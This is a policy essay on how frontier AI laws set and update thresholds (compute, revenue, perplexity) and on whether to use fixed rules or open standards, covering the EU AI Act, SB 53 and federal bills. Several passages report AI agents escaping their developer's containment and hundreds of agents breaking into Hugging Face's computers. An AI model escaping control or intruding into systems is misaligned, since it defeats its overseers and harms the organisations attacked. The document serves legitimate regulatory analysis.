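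More recent export controls show how precisely a company can design around a fixed limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted AI chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The government dropped the data-exchange test a year later.

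The lesson of MTOPS for AI law is that an agency needs the power to change the measure as well as the number. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027, but not switch to a different measure. American officials used roughly the same power in 2001, when they raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, a unit their own auditors had just criticised.

### Ways to keep a limit current

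The EU AI Act gives the Commission wider powers. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds "when necessary" so that they reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and indicators. It does this by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is much quicker than amending the Act. The Commission does not seem to have changed the 10²⁵ figure.

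Article 51(3) does not make clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. It mentions "algorithmic improvements" as a reason to act, and these let developers reach a dangerous capability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. The Commission has to decide whether the aim is to cover dangerous models or only the most advanced ones before it can pick a number.

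The definition in Article 3(64) suggests a concern with new capabilities. It describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed "the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so the threshold rises as the best models improve. Suppose the best models score 100 on a respected test in January and 130 in December. A new model that scores 100 has high-impact capabilities in January but probably not in December, although it can help a novice hack a hospital equally well in both months. That makes sense if the purpose is to study dangers nobody has seen before and if defences against the older ones have caught up, but much less sense for a danger that stays the same.

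When a developer starts training a model, it also cannot know how good its competitors' models will be by the time it finishes. The 10²⁵ presumption gives the developer a fixed number to plan around. In the December example, the presumption may also keep the weaker model covered by the law.

An early version of SB 1047 used a similar comparison but fixed its date. It covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations "in 2024". That level would have stayed the same while more efficient models reached it, which suits a danger that does not change. But someone would have had to measure the 2024 level years later. The text relied on commonly used benchmarks, which become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1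 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores stop rising at around 93%, and the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one.

The final version dropped this comparison and covered only models that had both exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains why the change from "or" to "and" mattered. A second test joined by "or" covers efficient models that fall below the compute threshold, while one joined by "and" exempts models that have become cheap to train. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training with 10²⁶ operations costs about $174 million. If prices fell by 30% a year, the same training would cost $85 million after two years, and the law would no longer cover a model of that size.

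SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, relies on people to notice such changes. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are sensible criteria for any fixed limit, but the department can only advise. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced this power with the annual report, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If legislators act on the first report during 2027, the change will normally take effect in January 2028. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it will by then be about 65% lower than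 when the department reported.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on the state keeping this definition up to date. Some Californian officials now want a limit that is updated more quickly. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker that would cap the share of computing power the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

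Annual revenue is another possible test. SB 53 puts heavier duties on a frontier developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act will use the same figure from January 2027. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Revenue is easier to check because it appears in the accounts, and a company knows by January which duties it will have that year. Revenue is a weak indicator of danger, though, because a laboratory funded by investors can spend $3 billion on training and have no revenue.

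| Method | Who changes the limit | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, EU Article 51(3) | The Commission | Some months after a proposal | The Commission may not act |
| Comparison with the best models, EU Article 3(64) | Nobody has to | At once | Developers cannot plan around it |
| Annual review, SB 53 | The legislature, on advice | Usually a year or more | Legislators can ignore the advice |
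| Quarterly caps, California bill | An emergency services office | Three months | Little time to adjust plans |
| Revenue of $500 million | Nobody has to | The following year | Misses companies that live on investment |

The Commission's power looks best in principle because it can be used quickly and allows the measure itself to be changed, though a legislature that adopted it would also want a deadline for using it. The quarterly caps are faster, but a training run can last longer than three months, so a developer could start one lawfully and exceed the limit before it finished. An agency could avoid that by applying each new cap only to runs that begin after it takes effect.

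### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that no property of a model works well as a legal trigger. They would have the law cover the large companies that develop frontier AI, identified by something like their total annual spending on AI research and development. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about each product.

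Their best argument concerns what a company does besides releasing models. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a spy might steal a new training method. A company might run its most capable agents only on its own computers, as OpenAI was doing when those agents broke out in July. A law that applies only once a model passes a set number does not suit these cases well. A spending test also removes the incentive to design a model that stops just short of a limit, since the company is covered whatever it trains and however anyone counts synthetic data or failed runs.

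A spending limit can miss a small company with a dangerous model. Suppose a law covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year, and that in 2024 it cost $1.6 billion to train a model that could plan a serious cyberattack. If the compute needed halves three times in the next two years, the same capability will cost $200 million in 2026, even if chips get no cheaper. A company that trains one such model a year would then be well below the limit, so a spending limit goes out of date just as a compute threshold does.

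Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that their proposal is about dangers nobody has met before, which should appear first at the companies that spend the most. The United States has only five to ten such companies, and watching them would give governments warning before a capability spread. They also accept that rules about models and uses should keep some role. The reply is good as long as governments act during the two years, because the warning alone does not protect anyone from the smaller company.

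SB 53 already mixes the two approaches, since its heavier duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have enough revenue. But a serious incident at a covered company may still not be reportable. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents broke into the company's computers, serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold is also a fixed limit, since losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the same incident reportable in the EU.

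California may come to rely less on thresholds of either kind. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November that include baseline standards for all AI companies. A rule for all companies would avoid arguments about which ones exceed a threshold, but even a five-person start-up would have to comply with it.

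### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed measuring what a model has learned instead of how much work went into training it. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI laboratories agree on common limits based partly on perplexity. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, took up the idea. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

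Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the token that comes next a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. A lower loss is better. They measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

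The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for loss, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these are perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, so the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. This apparently small improvement in prediction came with a large change in what the models could do, so a limit would have to specify the loss to at least two decimal places.

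Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power as a basis for a limit. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the model's compute total falls but its perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but for this reason thinks it is much better than computing power alone.

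Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published his own company's loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The most serious is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's own index of capability:

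| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but ranks only third in capability. A limit at 0.89 would have covered it but not o1 or o3, which were more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. SB 53's compute threshold is better designed on this point because it counts the operations used in reinforcement learning.

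Kaplan's second objection is that a laboratory can alter its loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. A limit would give developers a reason to make their scores look bad, when they normally want them to look good. A laboratory whose test consists of computer code could leave most code out of pretraining and teach programming afterwards with reinforcement learning. Its loss would stay well above the limit while its model became an excellent programmer. Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If one model's tokens average four characters and another's average five, losses of 0.8 and 1.0 per token both equal 0.2 per character and represent the same skill. An agreement would have to specify the unit, or a laboratory could evade the limit by using longer tokens.

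He also warns that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The 1997 export rule had a similar side effect, since a limit on single computers gave buyers a reason to link small ones together. The side effect of a pretraining cap could be worse than the original problem if reinforcement learning teaches models to get high scores in ways their developers did not intend.

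At present nobody outside a laboratory can check its figure. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so a score of 0.80 at one company cannot be compared with 0.80 at the other. They keep the code secret because a model that had seen the test during training would predict it too well. An independent body could check and compare the figures without revealing the test by keeping one secret collection of text and testing every laboratory's models on it. The proposal suggests a fixed rule but does not include such a body. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

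Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. If crossing any one limit triggered the safeguards, a laboratory would gain little by manipulating its loss. But although a laboratory can calculate how many operations training will take and forecast its loss fairly well before it starts, it can test whether a model evades monitoring only once the model exists. By then the laboratory has spent the money, and the model may already be running on its computers.

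## Choosing between moving standards and fixed limits for frontier AI

A frontier AI law needs some requirements that are fixed in advance, such as a compute threshold, and others that are left open until a model exists. Its drafters have to decide which requirements to fix and which to leave open. Kaplow's 1992 comparison of rules and standards is the usual place to start.

### How often will anyone need the answer?

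Legislators or regulators have to work out what a rule should require before they can write it, so rules usually cost more to write than standards. With a standard, each person who wants to comply has to work out what it requires, and a court has to do so again if there is a dispute. Kaplow argues that the choice between them depends largely on how often the same situation comes up. Millions of people drive every day, so it makes sense to study road safety once and post a speed limit. Detailed rules aren't worth writing for accidents so unusual that each happens only once. He adds that people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can find out cheaply what that is.

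Technology adds another factor, which is how long the rule stays useful. A rule saves money overall if:

extra cost of writing it < uses per year × years it lasts × saving per use

Suppose a detailed rule on testing models for hacking skills costs $6 million more to write than a sentence requiring "adequate" tests, but saves a developer $100,000 in legal and expert advice on each release. If six companies each release four models a year, they would save $2.4 million a year. The savings would take two and a half years to cover the extra cost, but testing methods may change within a year.

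These figures support a standard for frontier developers, but they leave out disasters. If a clear rule cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth another $10 million a year, and the cost of drafting it would hardly matter. An outdated rule could raise the chance by as much. When harm is this large and irreversible, how often the law is applied matters less than whether developers take the right precautions.

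Because there are so few developers, a regulator can also apply an open standard to each model before its release, as German authorities did for each nuclear reactor. No government could do this for each driver. If a review takes five specialists two months, 24 reviews a year would require 20 full-time specialists.

### Speed, proof, knowledge and delay

Four other considerations help to decide which form suits a provision.

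How much of the time a rule is wrong depends on how fast AI changes compared with how fast the regulator can respond. Suppose a rule is right for eight months and takes 12 to revise. If the regulator starts the revision on the day it issues the rule, the rule is wrong for a third of its life. If it waits until the rule has gone wrong, the rule is wrong for 12 months out of 20.

Outsiders also need to be able to check whether a company is following a rule. An inspector can compare a compute total with hardware records, but cannot judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate without access to the model and people who understand it.

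The people who know enough to write detailed rules for frontier AI mostly work for the developers. A regulator who writes those rules without their knowledge will probably get some of them wrong. A standard lets developers use what they know, but it also lets them hide it. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs, but a developer that wants a weaker standard can exaggerate the cost of a safeguard, or delay adopting it so that it looks impractical. An open standard therefore works better alongside a duty to disclose.

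Finally, a ruling can take years. The tugs lost their barges in March 1928, and the appeals court ruled 52 months later, in July 1932. LAION downloaded the photograph in the second half of 2021 and won its appeal about four years later, in December 2025, but the case is still not over. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, o1 that September, GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and o3 that April, an average of less than four months apart. At that pace, a 52-month wait would span about 14 releases. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart, so even if only whole-number versions count as generations, the wait would span nearly two.

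A late ruling can still influence conduct if companies predict it correctly. It can also guide later cases, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) discusses precedent as part of how legal commands evolve. The ruling on radios was still useful in 1932 because tug owners faced much the same choice as in 1928. But a ruling in 2030 on how a company should have contained its agents in 2026 may concern a method nobody uses any more. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, but they must then decide with little evidence.

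### Principles now, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, and making the law more specific as safety practices mature. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor companies' compliance, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. Some requirements could be specific rules from the start, because the right level of detail can differ between requirements.

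Their proposal rests on seven assumptions. They think that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators lack expertise and information. Even so, they expect regulators to be better at judging what a company does than at writing detailed rules. Finally, they think developers can cope with the uncertainty. They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

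Regulators who lack expertise may still be able to judge the companies, because an examiner can often spot a bad answer without being able to write a good one. But there must be enough examiners, since a check before release binds developers only as far as the evaluator has the capacity to carry it out. Khan (2026) makes this point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* about a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026.

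This approach fits frontier safeguards well, but only if governments adopt all of it. A legislature can write a principle quickly but needs years to build a staff of evaluators. If it wrote the principle and put off building the staff, companies whose incentives differ from the public's would decide for themselves what the principle meant, and a crude rule might protect people better.

Schuett and colleagues also expect the move towards rules to happen "over time", which leaves open when a given practice should become a rule. One usable sign that a test is ready is that separate teams keep getting the same result when they run it on the same model. Until then, if a rule required the test, the result would depend on who ran it.

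### Leaving it to the courts

Dickinson would rely mostly on existing general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to video games, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. Legislators acting on that fear have to guess how the technology will develop. The companies with the most at stake lobby hardest over the new rules, and their smaller rivals may be unable to afford compliance. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Courts avoid many of these problems because they decide one dispute at a time, after the facts are known, using principles that apply to everyone.

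California's recent suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face gives Dickinson some support, because the state did not need a new AI statute to bring it. He thinks changes in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general", so he does not rule out all new legislation.

His argument is weakest for disasters too large for the company to pay for. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so under Hand's formula the developer should pay for a $200 million safeguard that would remove the danger. But if the company is worth $50 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $50 million. They would save money by skipping the safeguard and risking bankruptcy.

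Dickinson could answer that people also predicted disasters from earlier inventions and that most never happened, which is a fair reason to doubt any particular forecast. But OpenAI's agents broke into a company's computers in July, which an earlier invention like comic books could not do. Courts also need someone to bring a case, and a disaster that kills enough people or destroys enough evidence may leave nobody able to bring one.

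### Rules that more people can reopen

Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, argues that legislators should stop trying to write laws that will last unchanged. He examined eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against 14 criteria for how well a law can adapt. About three quarters require some data to be collected on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. Reviews typically come every three to five years, and six of the eight laws contain wording such as "where appropriate" that lets officials skip a review. Only the European Commission can start the process of amending any of the eight.

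He would divide each law into modules. Legislators would keep basic matters such as liability and fundamental rights in the main statute, while regulators could change technical details such as compute limits much faster. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could also trigger a review once a preset threshold was met. For example, if a testing institute found that a model below the compute limit could plan serious cyberattacks, the Commission would have to reconsider the limit.

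Review triggers would help with the EU's compute threshold, which the Commission can in practice leave unchanged. But they also create work. If each of 27 national authorities started a review once every three years, the Commission would face nine a year on the same law. Developers would also find it hard to plan if a limit could change after each review. A legislature could reduce both problems by combining requests and setting a minimum period between changes, except in emergencies.

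Article 7(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list if the use no longer poses significant risks, so Schrepel is too harsh when he writes that Article 7 only lets it add uses. His larger criticism still holds, because the Commission might never use its power to change the list.

### A ban until someone shows it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

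One argument for a ban is that the harm could be irreversible. If people lost control of an AI system far more capable than they were, they might never regain it, so a court ruling afterwards would be useless. Applying a standard beforehand would not help either, because nobody has a reliable test of whether safeguards would hold against such a system. A ban also addresses competition between laboratories, each of which may be willing to stop if its rivals do but cannot make them stop by being careful itself.

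A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that puts this argument into legal form. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have governments track AI chips so that inspectors could check compliance. This meets the need for a verifiable rule, but the limit is so low that it would forbid repeating the 2024 training run for Llama 3 70B, which did no obvious harm. The limit would also allow more capable models over time. If the computing needed to reach a given capability keeps halving every eight months, training that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. The draft therefore also restricts research into dangerous AI methods, which is much harder to detect than a large data centre.

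Supporters of a ban like this have to justify its harms, including the delay or loss of medicines and other discoveries. They can reply that extinction, unlike delay, is irreversible. How convincing this reply is depends on how likely one thinks a loss of control is, and estimates differ enormously.

Lifting even this fixed limit depends on a standard, since someone has to decide when scientific consensus is broad enough, and the short statement doesn't specify who. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* comments favourably on a Senate bill that could help fill this gap. The bill would require the US Department of Energy to evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

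### Three state laws and three federal proposals

Legislators have mostly chosen something between these positions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, documents explaining how they manage serious risks.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish such a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

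New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frameworks but allows developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but the audits do not start until 2028.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three main proposals on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

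| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Introduced in July, since revised | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
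| Main control | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Approval required before release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |

Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the Act.

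None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded FRONTIER, would have blocked state laws about AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of FRONTIER also restricted states. A federal law with such a block is more dangerous when it goes out of date, because states cannot fill the gap. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in a press release from her office.

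### Who the law covers

A fixed rule should normally determine which companies a frontier AI law covers. Thousands of companies need to know whether the law applies to them, even though it covers almost none of them, and developers need to know before they start training.

A rule will still miss some dangerous models, so the regulator should also be able to designate individual models as covered. The EU already combines the two. This power reduces legal certainty only slightly if the regulator must give reasons and a designation does not apply retroactively.

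In July, supporters of FRONTIER preferred a test based on spending. The office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, who sponsored that version, praised it for tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research, which leaves smaller companies free to build products. A spending test is easy to check but, like a compute threshold, goes out of date as capabilities get cheaper.

### Which safeguards it requires

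A standard suits safeguards much better than a fixed limit does, because the right safeguards change within months and developers know the most about them. Schuett and colleagues assume these same conditions. The harm may be irreversible, so someone independent should apply the standard before release instead of leaving it to a court.

FRONTIER would give this job to licensed verifiers, who would judge whether each very large developer's framework, if followed properly, was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that freezing even perfect rules in place "won't work" (statement in Capitol Releases).

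Verifiers can be too lenient, though. If developers choose and pay them, a verifier that fails too many models will lose customers. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of FRONTIER required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether auditors were still independent of the companies they audited. A regulator could also assign verifiers itself, or have a second verifier repeat a sample of the tests.

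The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem of paid verifiers by using government evaluators, but the government must then hire enough of them. Under Khan's argument, the requirement would protect people only as far as those evaluators could keep up with the models. A legislature could decide in advance whether a model must wait or can go ahead if its review is late. Making the model wait puts the burden of understaffing on developers, who can lobby for more evaluators, while letting it go ahead puts that burden on the public.

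Some safeguards can already be written as fixed rules. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The need for an off switch will probably not change with the next model. A regulator can test that ability with a drill, for instance by choosing a data centre without warning and timing the shutdown. But a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have already downloaded, so the duty does little for a model whose weights are public.

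### What it forbids

There is a strong case for a fixed prohibition when the harm is irreversible, provided that people can tell whether someone has broken the prohibition. This is hard to tell for recursive self-improvement.

Suppose a law bans AI research unless a human approves each experiment. A laboratory could have one employee approve 500 experiments an hour, which leaves about seven seconds for each. The laboratory would comply even though AI did nearly all the research. A minimum of ten minutes per approval would stop this, but it would also slow harmless experiments, and the employee might spend the ten minutes doing something else.

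The SAFE AI Act would deal with this partly through a standard. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, require companies to maintain specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim expects this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Because the oversight must be "meaningful", CAISI could reject the seven-second approvals. Once CAISI specified a company's level of oversight, the company would at least know what it had to do.

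Emergencies need something faster. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure for stopping, restricting or pausing the deployment of a model that poses substantial risks to public safety. This would fix the procedure in advance without listing the specific dangers it covers. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version let a developer that received an emergency order request a quick hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary had to justify the order. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day. This process is fairer than the order against LabMD because the developer can find out what it has to stop before the penalties build up.

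A power to block models also partly offsets the slowness of negligence law. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators in September wanted both that power and a duty of care for AI companies. The duty would encourage precautions and let injured people sue, while the blocking power would let officials act before a court ruled. But the negotiators' draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so a weak duty could have left people with less protection than before.

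### When companies must report incidents

A reporting deadline should be a fixed number of hours or days. A requirement to report "promptly" makes it easier for a company that would rather not report to delay, and a fixed deadline goes out of date more slowly than a list of safety tests.

A fixed reporting deadline can still be too long. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. If a developer noticed such an attack as it started and took the full 72 hours to report it, the report would arrive about half a day after the attack ended. Under a 15-day deadline, it could arrive more than 12 days after. Schrepel criticises even the 72-hour deadline because a model could spread around the world and cause harm in that time.

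But after a few hours a company may not know what happened, and a hurried report may be wrong. EU rules for banks and other financial firms address this by splitting the report into three. After a major computer incident, a firm must normally send a short first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller report within the next 72 hours, and a final one within about a month. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI varies the deadline with the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health.

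The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's definition, so a 72-hour deadline in California would have made no difference. The July version of FRONTIER had a better definition. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts four kinds of critical safety incident in it, three of which required no harm. Reporting incidents that cause no harm also takes little work, since an unimportant report wastes a few hours, whereas a missing one can leave every other developer exposed to the same fault.

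Requiring companies to report incidents even when they cause no harm could overwhelm the regulator. If 20 companies each reported 50 blocked escape attempts a day, it would receive 365,000 reports a year. A sensible definition could require a separate report each time an agent gets past a restriction, and a monthly count of failed attempts.

### A fixed entrance to a moving duty

The EU AI Act and SB 53 both use a number to decide who is covered and then impose duties that can change. In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training must normally evaluate it with methods that reflect the state of the art. The developer can tell early that this duty will apply, and it cannot satisfy the duty in 2027 by repeating the tests of 2024. Kaplow's comparison and the other considerations support this combination, because many companies have to ask whether they are covered, but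 only a few have to work out what safeguards they need.

A law that combines a fixed threshold with a moving standard fails when a dangerous model stays below the threshold, because the duty then does not apply, however demanding it has become. Suppose a law covers half the models that could cause a disaster, and its duties prevent 80% of disasters from the models it covers. It then prevents 40% of disasters overall. Making the duties strict enough to prevent 90% raises that to 45%, but keeping the original duties and extending coverage to 80% of dangerous models raises it to 64%. Legislators who spend months negotiating the safeguards and then copy the threshold from an older law may therefore prevent fewer disasters than if they had spent that time on the threshold.

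A moving standard can also fail because nobody outside the company raises it. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it uses recognised standards and industry best practices, and to follow its own framework, but no official has to approve that framework, so a company can promise little and easily keep its promises. If its competitors adopt a better method for containing agents, it can explain why it has not and still comply. Publication does let customers, journalists and future claimants compare companies, and under *Hooper* a court could find that a company's published framework fell short of reasonable care.

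The Illinois audits could help, depending on what the auditors look for. If they check only whether a company followed its framework, they will catch broken commitments but not weak ones. A yearly audit also leaves long gaps. A company that releases four models a year could release one the day after an audit and replace it before the next.

The SAFE AI Act also has a timing problem. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait". At the earlier rate of progress, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by nearly 80% in that time. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations when the president signs the bill would take about 2 × 10²⁵ when the main duties begin. If Congress fixed an entry threshold in the bill, that threshold might need revising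 before it first applied.

Another part of the SAFE AI Act would combine the two forms differently. CAISI could require a developer to specify limits on how quickly its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep to those limits. For example, a developer might commit to raising its best score on an agreed capability index by no more than 10 points in any three months. That commitment would be as clear as a speed limit while it lasted, and CAISI could ask for a different one when circumstances changed.

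Such a limit is useful only if it is low enough to affect what the company does. In the scores Kaplan published, o1 was 15.5 points ahead of GPT-4o, which came out a few months earlier. A limit of 10 points would have forced OpenAI to hold o1 back or release a weaker version first, while a limit of 30 would have changed nothing. CAISI would therefore need the power to reject a company's number and enough expertise to know when to use it.
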